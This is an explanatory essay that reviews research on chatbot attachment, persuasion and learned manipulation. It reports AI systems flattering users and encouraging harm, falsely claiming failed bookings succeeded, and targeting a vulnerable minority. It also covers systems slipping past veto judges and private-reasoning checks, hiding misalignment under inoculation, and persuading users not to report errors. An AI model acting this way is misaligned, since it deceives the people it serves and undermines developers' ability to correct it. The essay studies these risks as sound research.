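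Adults choose many one-sided attachments, such as to novelists and football clubs, and outsiders are poor judges of which ones are worth having. That is a good reason not to treat attachment to a chatbot as proof of manipulation, but it doesn't justify whatever an operator does with the attachment afterwards. Choosing a companion chatbot for comfort doesn't mean agreeing to let it recommend a sponsor's products in the same affectionate tone, so respect for users' choices is a reason to object to such covert steering.

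The objection is also weaker where what people say conflicts with what they do. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people kept writing to Jessie while saying they wanted to leave.

### Are attached users easier to persuade?

None of this shows that a chatbot can change an attached user's mind more easily than an unattached user's. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen raises the possibility that a system could use the rapport it has built to persuade people more effectively, but does not report this as a finding.

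The most relevant experiment suggests otherwise. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 participants learned about an invented city planning a flood barrier. They read experts' advice to set aside money for risks, decided whether to approve it, and then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. For some participants the assistant was warm, praising their questions and using emojis. For some it also explained things in terms of their job or hobbies.

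The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts most. Warmth alone and tailored explanations alone each made the assistant less persuasive, but combining them brought it back to roughly the level of the plain version. With every version, most people who had approved the budget changed their decision, and neither feature detectably affected how many did. People who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded, but warmth didn't persuade them through trust.

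*CompanionSim* (2026) similarly reports that people who rated artificial conversations liked the chatbots less, and trusted their competence less, when they behaved like companions. But reading someone else's intimate conversation can be embarrassing, and the same words might seem kind to the person they were meant for.

Yazan and colleagues tested whether a warm manner, such as using emojis, makes a chatbot more persuasive in one short conversation, and it doesn't seem to. They didn't test the effect of an established friendship, such as when a user has confided in the same chatbot for a year.

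Two small studies tentatively suggest that rapport makes people easier to steer. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki (2025) put participants in a three-way chat with one AI that argued for a position and another that could be persuaded. Participants changed their attitudes most when the second AI was persuaded and the chat had begun with an icebreaker. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people text for a week with two partners, a human and an AI, both presented as human. Participants trusted the AI more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's.

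The study behind the second result compared an AI with a person, not attached people with unattached ones, so it doesn't prove that emotional trust makes people obey. The AI may have asked more skilfully or at better moments, which may also be why people trusted it. Unlike users of companion apps, the participants didn't know they were talking to a machine.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with the friendlier versions scored slightly higher on a measure of reliance, which included whether they had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. This is another hint that attachment may make users easier to steer, but the scores were self-reported, and the measure also counted wanting to talk to the AI between sessions. People who act on more of an AI's advice are also not necessarily acting on bad advice.

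When Kirk and colleagues increased a model's warmth from −1.5 to +1.5 in automated tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. A chatbot that agrees with everything doesn't change its user's mind, though it may harden the views they already have. The danger would come if an operator let a companion agree with its user for months and then had it disagree about one important matter, such as a vote or an investment, but nobody has tested this.

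A proper test would compare two effects. One is how much the steering changes the choices of people who have spent weeks with a friendly chatbot. The other is how much the same steering changes the choices of people who have spent those weeks with a cold one:

[P(x | steering, friendly) − P(x | no steering, friendly)] − [P(x | steering, cold) − P(x | no steering, cold)]

An operator might want users to choose Brand A. If steering led 20 more users in every 100 to choose it with a friendly chatbot, but only 15 more with a cold one, friendliness would account for the extra 5 percentage points. Even if there were no difference, attachment could still help the operator, because attached users come back more often and each visit is another chance to steer them.

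Kirk and colleagues have collected data that could partly answer this question. Every week, their participants discussed moral dilemmas with the chatbot, and whether to give some of a £5 bonus to charity. The 2025 paper leaves those results for a separate paper. If the friendlier versions were more persuasive from the first week, the likely cause would be their manner, but an advantage that appeared only as people grew attached would be the first good evidence that the attachment itself makes users easier to steer.

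## How can a system learn to manipulate when nobody asked it to?

A system can learn to manipulate people if its training rewards it for how they react, because changing people is one way to get better reactions. A companion app could learn to foster attachment this way without anyone intending it. Researchers have produced such manipulation in simulations, and in April 2025 OpenAI mistakenly released a model to the public that showed a milder form of it. It is much less clear how often this happens in ordinary use.

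### Why changing the user can pay

Many AI systems learn partly through reinforcement learning. The system tries something, gets a score called a reward, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the reward is the user's reaction, such as a rating or a return visit. That reaction depends both on what the system does now and on the user's current preferences, which the system's earlier behaviour may have changed. So the system can get the same score by giving people what they want or by making them want something that is easier to provide.

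Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this into mathematics. Leaving out some details, a system trained on reactions as they happen maximizes

R(a₀, θ₀) + R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + …

where a is the system's action at each step and θ is the user's state of mind at that step, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action can also alter the next θ. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. But this turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives it 100 points for each one after that. By the third, the system has done better than if it had left him alone.

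Here is an invented example with less extreme numbers. A chatbot can serve its user by answering well and letting them get on with their day, which earns it a reward of 1 per conversation. Or it can cultivate dependence, for instance by hinting that the user's friends don't really understand them. This puts users off at first, so it earns only 0.6 in each of the first three conversations. After that, they rely on the chatbot and rate it higher, so it earns 1.3 per conversation.

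| Conversations that count | Total from serving | Total from cultivating dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.9 |

Cultivating dependence earns 0.4 less reward than the other strategy in each of the first three conversations, or 1.2 less in total, and 0.3 more in each later one. It makes up the loss in four more conversations, so the two strategies break even at seven. Some training methods have no cut-off but give each conversation a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. With these numbers, cultivating dependence would then win in the long run if that fraction were above about 83%.

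The 2024 paper proves a more general result for a simple class of cases. If a changed user would give a higher average reward than the system could ever get from the unchanged one, then changing the user is the best strategy over a long enough horizon (the period over which rewards count).

This can happen without the chatbot wanting anything or having a concept of dependence. Its behaviour varies a little at random, and training makes the variants with higher total scores more common. If hints that a user's friends are unreliable tend to come before higher totals, the chatbot will give more of those hints. Its developers may see only that the average score is rising, as they hoped.

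An incentive to manipulate doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will learn to do it. A chatbot that cultivates dependence for only one conversation loses 0.4 points. Training has to happen to find a strategy that scores worse three times in a row, then connect the later gains to what the chatbot did at the start. This is difficult, which gives some protection for as long as training methods are bad at it.

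### Rewarding each conversation separately

The obvious fix is to score each conversation on its own. Serving the user then always scores higher, 1 against 0.6, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the user dependent on it in the future.

Shortening a system's horizon removes one kind of manipulation but can encourage another, the kind that is rewarded immediately. Flattery can earn a high rating in the same conversation, and so can a false assurance that a task is finished. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately but makes people trust the recommendations less later. A system rewarded only for immediate clicks will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

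*MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, proposes training the system only on the reward for its next action, but letting that reward include an overseer's judgment of whether the action is wise in the long run. People's later reactions don't affect the reward, so training doesn't encourage the system to change them. In the invented example, an overseer could mark down the hint about the user's friends, but only if the overseer recognises it as manipulative.

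The incentive can also return without anyone changing the reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained several short-sighted systems in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Although none of the systems took the future into account, the selection rewarded long-term effects by favouring whichever systems had ended up with users who were easy to predict. In a simulated news service, this made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each system between groups of users so that it couldn't benefit from its own influence. That worked in very simple tests but not in the news simulation.

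A company does something similar if it trains a chatbot on single conversations, tries several versions on the public for a month, and keeps the version that people return to most. A version that makes users dependent on it could get the most return visits over that month, and the company would then keep it.

Judging a system by what its users wanted at the outset doesn't solve the problem either. A therapy chatbot built to satisfy someone's original preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the person would otherwise have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person an AI should satisfy. Each either rewards some influence that people might reject or is so cautious that the AI's best choice is often to do nothing.

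### What recommender systems showed

Researchers worried about this in recommender systems, which choose posts, videos and articles, before they worried about it in chatbots. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with suggesting that such a system might learn to change people's interests as well as follow them. They call this user tampering, and define it as learnable if a system could raise its reward by influencing users' opinions. They say a system exploits it if the system recommends something it wouldn't have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

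They then built a simulation in which this happened. An algorithm recommended a series of 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for each click. The simulated users came to favour their own side more strongly whenever they saw an article from the other side. With a left-wing user, the algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning the user's preferences. Then it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked on. For the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, it recommended what they already liked.

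The algorithm learned to polarise people without a deep neural network, which illustrates how little sophistication the strategy requires. A crude alternative, recommending at random for a while and then sticking with the most successful source, earned a similar number of clicks, yet training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy.

Short-sighted systems can also change what people like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose preferences drifted in response to what they saw. A recommender that planned ahead pushed everyone toward the same tastes, and one that considered only the next click did so less strongly. When the researchers penalised a recommender for moving preferences too far from where random recommendations would have led them, it could still keep users engaged.

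Researchers still disagree about whether real recommenders learn to manipulate people. Large platforms including YouTube and Facebook have used reinforcement learning, and experiments on real people have found that changing what a feed shows can affect moods and beliefs. Both facts support the idea, but neither shows that an algorithm has learned to exploit its influence. The simulated users polarised because the researchers had programmed them to, and Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their environment was highly abstracted. The 2022 paper says that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

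Although Beth Barnes may be right that past alarms about social media were overblown, the simulations are still good evidence that ordinary training methods can find this strategy when it is available. They don't show how often it is available on a real platform.

### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed demonstration with chatbots. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Each round of training made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely.

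The researchers chose four kinds of conversation where they expected problems. In one, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. It learned to encourage them and even advised them on how to do it. In another, people asked for help with a booking and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. They gave the chatbot bad ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip.

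The third kind involved people who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. This is closest to the invented example, because the chatbot got higher ratings by first changing what the user did, though Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic. In the fourth, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with people's political views, however extreme. All these behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

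#### Targeting a small minority

In the first version of the therapy experiment, every user rewarded harmful encouragement, though presumably not all real users would. The researchers then had most users reward sensible advice and only a small share reward harmful encouragement. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background details and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The details hinted that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the result held without that hint.

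These users start at the fourth conversation of the invented example. The chatbot doesn't have to make users dependent, because it finds ones who already are. Scoring each conversation separately wouldn't prevent this.

Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model. An average over all users is a poor measure of a behaviour that only one in fifty of them will see.

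#### Which safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard had worked.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, also read the conversations before training and vetoed those it judged harmful. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested worked well everywhere. In the therapy conversations, the judge caught most of the bad replies, but training on the borderline ones that got through still led the chatbot to encourage harm. In the booking conversations, the vetoes stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but it learned instead to ask things like whether the user really wanted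 to visit New York in such weather, which is harder to object to.

Reading the model's reasoning didn't help much either. When the researchers let a trained therapy chatbot think in private before it replied, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so an overseer looking for a plan to exploit people would rarely have found one. The researchers call these justifications "motivated reasoning" and suggest that the model may have absorbed the excuses it had learned to give. What a model writes before answering may not reflect how it reaches the answer, so the justifications don't prove good or bad intent.

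#### How far the result goes

The researchers wrote the scenarios and told the simulated users what to reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. It does suggest that the number may not need to be large for a system to learn this behaviour. The experiment also didn't produce the slow cultivation described in the invented example. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. They reasonably expect this to change as training over longer periods improves, but they haven't shown that it will.

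Part of the result has held up well. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family. At about the same time, Wen and colleagues found a related effect in which models trained on human feedback misled real people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. The following spring, events at OpenAI confirmed the basic mechanism in a product, though not the targeting.

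### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model try to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for being correct, safe and liked. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the episode isn't clear evidence of what the ratings do on their own.

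The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users before release. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to go by the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that this decision had been a mistake. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

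Nobody asked for a sycophantic model, but some people at OpenAI had noticed a problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had specifically objected to the over-the-top validation, so the sycophancy was closer to carelessness than to an unforeseeable accident.

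They also report that the winning version did well in the trial partly because people were more likely to come back to it every day. Krueger and colleagues warned about this kind of selection, which can favour a version that makes people dependent even if nothing in training does. There is no evidence that it did so here. OpenAI says it looks at whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful, and usefulness is surely part of the reason they do.

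Restoring the earlier version, from March, didn't end the problem because it was also sycophantic. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions, so developers can reduce this behaviour when they try. But in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

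Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some of these people might have had a crisis anyway, and a list of cases can't show how many. The cases also aren't evidence that ChatGPT had learned to single out vulnerable people, as the simulated therapy chatbot did, because a model that validates everyone will also do the most harm to the few who believe something dangerous.

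OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help or backfire. If people come to regret having been flattered, measuring long-term satisfaction will penalize flattery, just as it penalizes clickbait. But if long-term satisfaction means that people are still happily using ChatGPT after ten conversations, the strategy that scores best in the invented example is cultivating dependence.

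### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contain

A company can also look for harm in the conversations people are already having. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as an AI leaving people with less accurate beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. It's rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone's values are, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

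Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations in three categories, each on a scale from none to severe.

| Category | What it covers | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms or supplies false beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the AI | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or messages to the AI | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

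The last column includes moderate cases as well as severe ones. Severe reality distortion occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. The researchers point out that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Personal subjects carried much more risk than technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

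Claude seldom invented falsehoods in the reality distortion cases and more often agreed too readily with what people already believed. Some thought relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against them, and Claude called ordinary coincidences proof of it. Users usually asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. In the action cases, people often had Claude write messages to partners or relatives and sent them unchanged. Some regretted it at once and made remarks like "it wasn't me".

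In most of these cases, the users chose the direction and Claude wasn't moving them toward anything in particular, so this isn't covert steering of the kind in the dishwasher example. We would expect this behavior from a system that had learned to please people, but people also ask for help with difficult messages because they want help.

#### The trend and the ratings

Sharma and colleagues also applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from about June, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed. As models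 get better at basic tasks, fewer people complain about failures, so personal conversations make up more of the rated sample.

In all three categories, people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, even when the transcript suggested that they had already adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only when people had made a judgment or taken an action that didn't fit their values, and in those conversations they often expressed regret.

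The most worrying result in the study is that users seem to rate conversations lower when they recognise harm in them and higher when the harm goes unrecognised. A developer who trained directly on these ratings would therefore tend to get more of the harm that users miss. The evidence is limited because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

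#### What the transcripts cannot show

The researchers couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so they would have missed slow changes like those in the invented example. They also had no comparison group, so they couldn't rule out that someone who already believed their family was spying on them would have become more convinced even without Claude.

The labels are uncertain. On a test set, Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a "mild" rating counts as agreeing with a "moderate" one. The classifier for people who treated Claude as their master also flagged people who wanted Claude to call them master. Severe reality distortion is so rare that one false alarm in every thousand conversations would produce more cases than the study found.

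Other errors make the figures too low. The first automatic filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. Sharma and colleagues say their figures aren't precise estimates, and the figures apply only to Claude.

Transcripts also can't show whether training caused any of this, so Sharma and colleagues tested part of the training process directly. Developers often train models using rewards from a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people will prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select from them. The selected replies were about as likely to be disempowering as replies picked at random.

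This softens the conclusion one might draw from Williams and colleagues. The preference model had learned to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and it neither encouraged manipulation, as raw user ratings might, nor discouraged it. Because the model scored single replies, the test couldn't detect an incentive to manipulate when the reward comes only after several conversations.

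## Does training or allowing a model to manipulate make it misaligned in other ways?

A model trained to win people over becomes less honest when it tries to do so. Whether it also behaves worse on tasks unrelated to persuasion is much less clear, because few researchers have looked.

Misalignment that spreads beyond the trained task is harder to trace than misalignment within it. If a company trains an assistant to sell dishwashers and the assistant starts inventing features, the company knows where to look for the problem. If the assistant also starts giving dangerous medical advice, the company may not connect that to the sales training. Most experiments on persuasion training have measured only dishonesty within the trained task, even when their titles suggest something broader.

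Manipulation could lead to wider misalignment in four ways. Bad habits learned in persuasion could spread to other tasks. Misled users could stop reporting errors, so developers would stop correcting those errors. A model with the goal of making people believe something could try to keep its influence. If a developer allows some steering, improper steering could be harder to recognise. Experiments have mostly tested the first of these, and the case for the other three depends more on reasoning.

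### How one bad habit can spread

The best evidence that bad behaviour spreads is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) the finished GPT-4o model on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them.

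Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But when asked questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal advice. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

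The insecure code alone doesn't seem to explain this. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, the same code didn't have this effect on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the training examples imply. Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice and risky financial tips.

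One popular explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its original training text, and fine-tuning it to do what a malicious person would do strengthens that whole character. Betley and colleagues cite research that found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Training on insecure code strengthened the feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also traces the effect to a persona that the model had before fine-tuning.

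If this is right, the risk of training a model to steer its users depends on what kind of character would steer them that way. A model trained to invent shortages of dishwashers resembles a con artist, who would probably behave badly elsewhere too. A model trained to argue soundly for Brand A is more like a lawyer, except that it hides who its client is. The code that made GPT-4o misaligned also had flaws that were not disclosed, so training a model to make honest arguments might still be unsafe if it also learns to conceal why it makes them.

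#### How reliable is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. GPT-4o became misaligned again, and its deception rose most, by 23 percentage points. But only two of the open models, both among the largest, became misaligned in both training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues had picked their eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was 6% instead of 20%.

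In five of the seven runs in which a model became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein could have prevented the misalignment by stopping the training early, when the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a different model that early stopping wouldn't work, because the skill and the misalignment developed too closely together. Whether it works may depend on the model, and a developer has to be checking for misalignment to know when to stop.

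Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, set a stricter standard. They count misalignment as emergent only if both the question and the bad content of the answer fall outside the subject of the training, and they check separately whether the model has simply become less capable. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. For each kind they calculated

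(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

which is how far the model moved toward behaving badly every time. A rise from 40% to 60%, for example, scores 0.33.

The models' average scores ranged from almost zero to 0.57. Deception rose in all eight models, though only negligibly in one. The two newest models were the least affected, but one of them, Gemma 4, still scored 0.43 for deception. The other, Qwen3.8, hardly changed, perhaps because the training method applied to only part of its unusual architecture.

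These results conflict less than they seem to. Domingues and colleagues also found that training on insecure code had no effect on how their open models answered the eight original questions, but those models were all smaller than the ones Schreiber and Goldstein found vulnerable. Training on blatantly bad advice had a much larger effect. Emergent misalignment is therefore real, but how much of it appears depends on the model, the training data and the questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced it, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. An apparently rapid recovery from misalignment largely disappeared once they controlled for reply length.

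### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to persuade, which none of the work above did. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who compared two versions of each message and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the preferred versions. In the variant shown in the table, the models also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message.

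Another AI model then checked the messages for false claims. A win rate of 50% would mean that training hadn't helped.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained version | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
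| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were told to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose by two or three percentage points, though not everyone would call that misalignment.

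The abstract makes the effects sound larger by reporting a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is about three more posts in every hundred (the last row of the table). It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts, populism and misrepresentation in sales rose again, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average.

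The paper calls its result "emergent misalignment", but it measured only the messages that the models had been trained to write. If a model learns to exaggerate when it is trained to sell, we can't tell from that alone whether it would lie about anything else.

#### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with a harder kind of training. They used 1,221 historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three messages to convince a larger Qwen model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when the prosecutor made something up.

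The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, and no part of it depended on honesty. After 100 rounds of training, the prosecutors raised a stubborn juror's stated probability from 10% to about 96% on average. The number of different misaligned tactics they used in each trial rose by more than a quarter. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change their mind increased the most. Invented facts rose from about one per trial to more than six.

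In one case, a man was accused of murdering someone dressed in white in a neighbourhood where people had been afraid of a ghost. The prosecutor told the juror that nobody had reported seeing a ghost that night, a claim that was not in the evidence.

Wei and colleagues also tested the trained models as a seller persuading someone to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient. The models invented more facts in these roles too, and the larger model's count more than doubled. The dishonesty therefore spread to new subjects, but these were still persuasion tasks, and the researchers didn't test whether the models had become worse at anything else.

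Honest tactics could also earn high rewards. In 8,800 further conversations, logical appeals tended to go with larger changes in the juror's belief, as did misrepresentation and invented evidence. A reward based only on belief doesn't distinguish honest tactics from deceptive ones, so training will reinforce whichever the model finds first.

#### What made the prosecutors more honest

Wei and colleagues then tried to remove the bad tactics while keeping the model persuasive. They first told the model which tactics were acceptable and which weren't, which helped a little, but the effect faded as training continued. The model sometimes used a tactic after identifying it as forbidden in its reasoning. Examples of honest persuasion from GPT-5.4-mini also helped at first, but that advantage shrank too.

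Changing the reward worked better. Leaving out the formatting bonus, the new reward was

final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × (number of misaligned tactics used)

so using one forbidden tactic cost as much as losing 30 percentage points of the juror's belief. The best results came from combining this penalty with the guidance and the examples from GPT-5.4-mini. Misaligned tactics fell by 72% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger one, and their effect on the juror's belief still grew by 31% and 49%. This put the two small models roughly level with GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 in the balance between persuasion and honesty.

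The penalty made the models more honest, but it also more than halved their gains in persuasiveness. With no restrictions, their effect on the juror had grown by about 76% and 132%. The same Qwen model acted as the juror, checked for bad tactics and supplied the penalty, so some of the improvement may come from tactics it didn't recognise as bad.

### Does the dishonesty leave the trained task?

*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of this question. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on about 1,000 arguments for harmless opinions, after removing all the deceptive ones. They then had a simulated user express doubt about a claim and counted how often the model tried to persuade the user of it without being asked.

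The model tried to persuade users of conspiracy theories 23% of the time before training and 59% of the time afterwards. For claims that would weaken human control of AI, such as that AI should be free of legal limits, the share rose from 25% to 33%. For plainly harmful claims, it rose from zero to 4%. In one of these cases, the model told a user who opposed kidnapping and torture that they might sometimes be necessary.

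This is more worrying than the Old Bailey result in one respect, because the training arguments were truthful and the topics benign. But the model may have just learned to take a side and argue for it, which would also lead it to defend conspiracy theories. Chang and colleagues compared it only with the original model, not with one fine-tuned on balanced answers to the same prompts. They also tested only one small model. Their result shows persuasion spreading to harmful subjects, but it doesn't show that a model trained to persuade will also write insecure code.

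The study by Domingues and colleagues is the best reason so far to think that training a model to manipulate can cause unrelated harm. They trained models on flattery, a common form of manipulation, and scores for other kinds of bad behaviour rose by an average of 0.33. This was more than twice the effect of training on incorrect financial advice. However, the researchers deliberately chose the most blatant version of each dataset they could find. A commercial assistant would more likely learn subtle flattery mixed in with a great deal of good advice.

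#### What if the developer says it is allowed?

Developers might be able to prevent wider misalignment by telling the model that steering users is part of its job. Some evidence supports this, since training on insecure code caused less misalignment when the users in the examples had asked for such code. Developers already use a similar technique called inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training examples saying that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting.

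*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculation can hide the problem instead of removing it. The inoculated models behaved well on ordinary questions, but could behave badly again when given the inoculating statement, a harmless prompt of a similar form, or even a prompt with the opposite meaning.

Diluting the bad examples had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the system prompt told it to format its answer like code, the rate rose to 22%. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained the model on recipes that contained poison only if they also contained fish. It then gave bad answers to people who said they were bored on a fishing trip, but not to people bored on a road trip.

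By the same logic, if a company trained an assistant to steer users only for paying sponsors, the assistant might pass every test that didn't involve a sponsor and still behave worse in other ways whenever one was present. Nobody has run that experiment, but it would be fairly cheap.

An instruction in a system prompt is less risky in this respect because it doesn't change the model's weights, so the next operator gets the same model. The instruction could still affect the conversation it appears in. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research in which examples of bad medical or security advice in the prompt were enough to make 2–17% of answers misaligned.

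### When errors stop being reported

Developers depend on users to tell them when a model gets something wrong. If the model can influence those users, it can make that feedback less reliable and so make its own errors harder to correct, even if it doesn't have a bad character.

Suppose a model makes errors in a share e of its answers, and users notice and report a share d of those errors. The developer sees only

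reported errors = e × d

and trains the model to reduce them. In an invented example, the model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and users report half of them, which gives 50 reports. One version of the model halves its errors, so the reports fall to 25. Another version makes 150 errors but explains them so convincingly that users report only a tenth, which gives 15 reports. Going by the reports, the developer would choose the second version, although it is three times as error-prone as the first.

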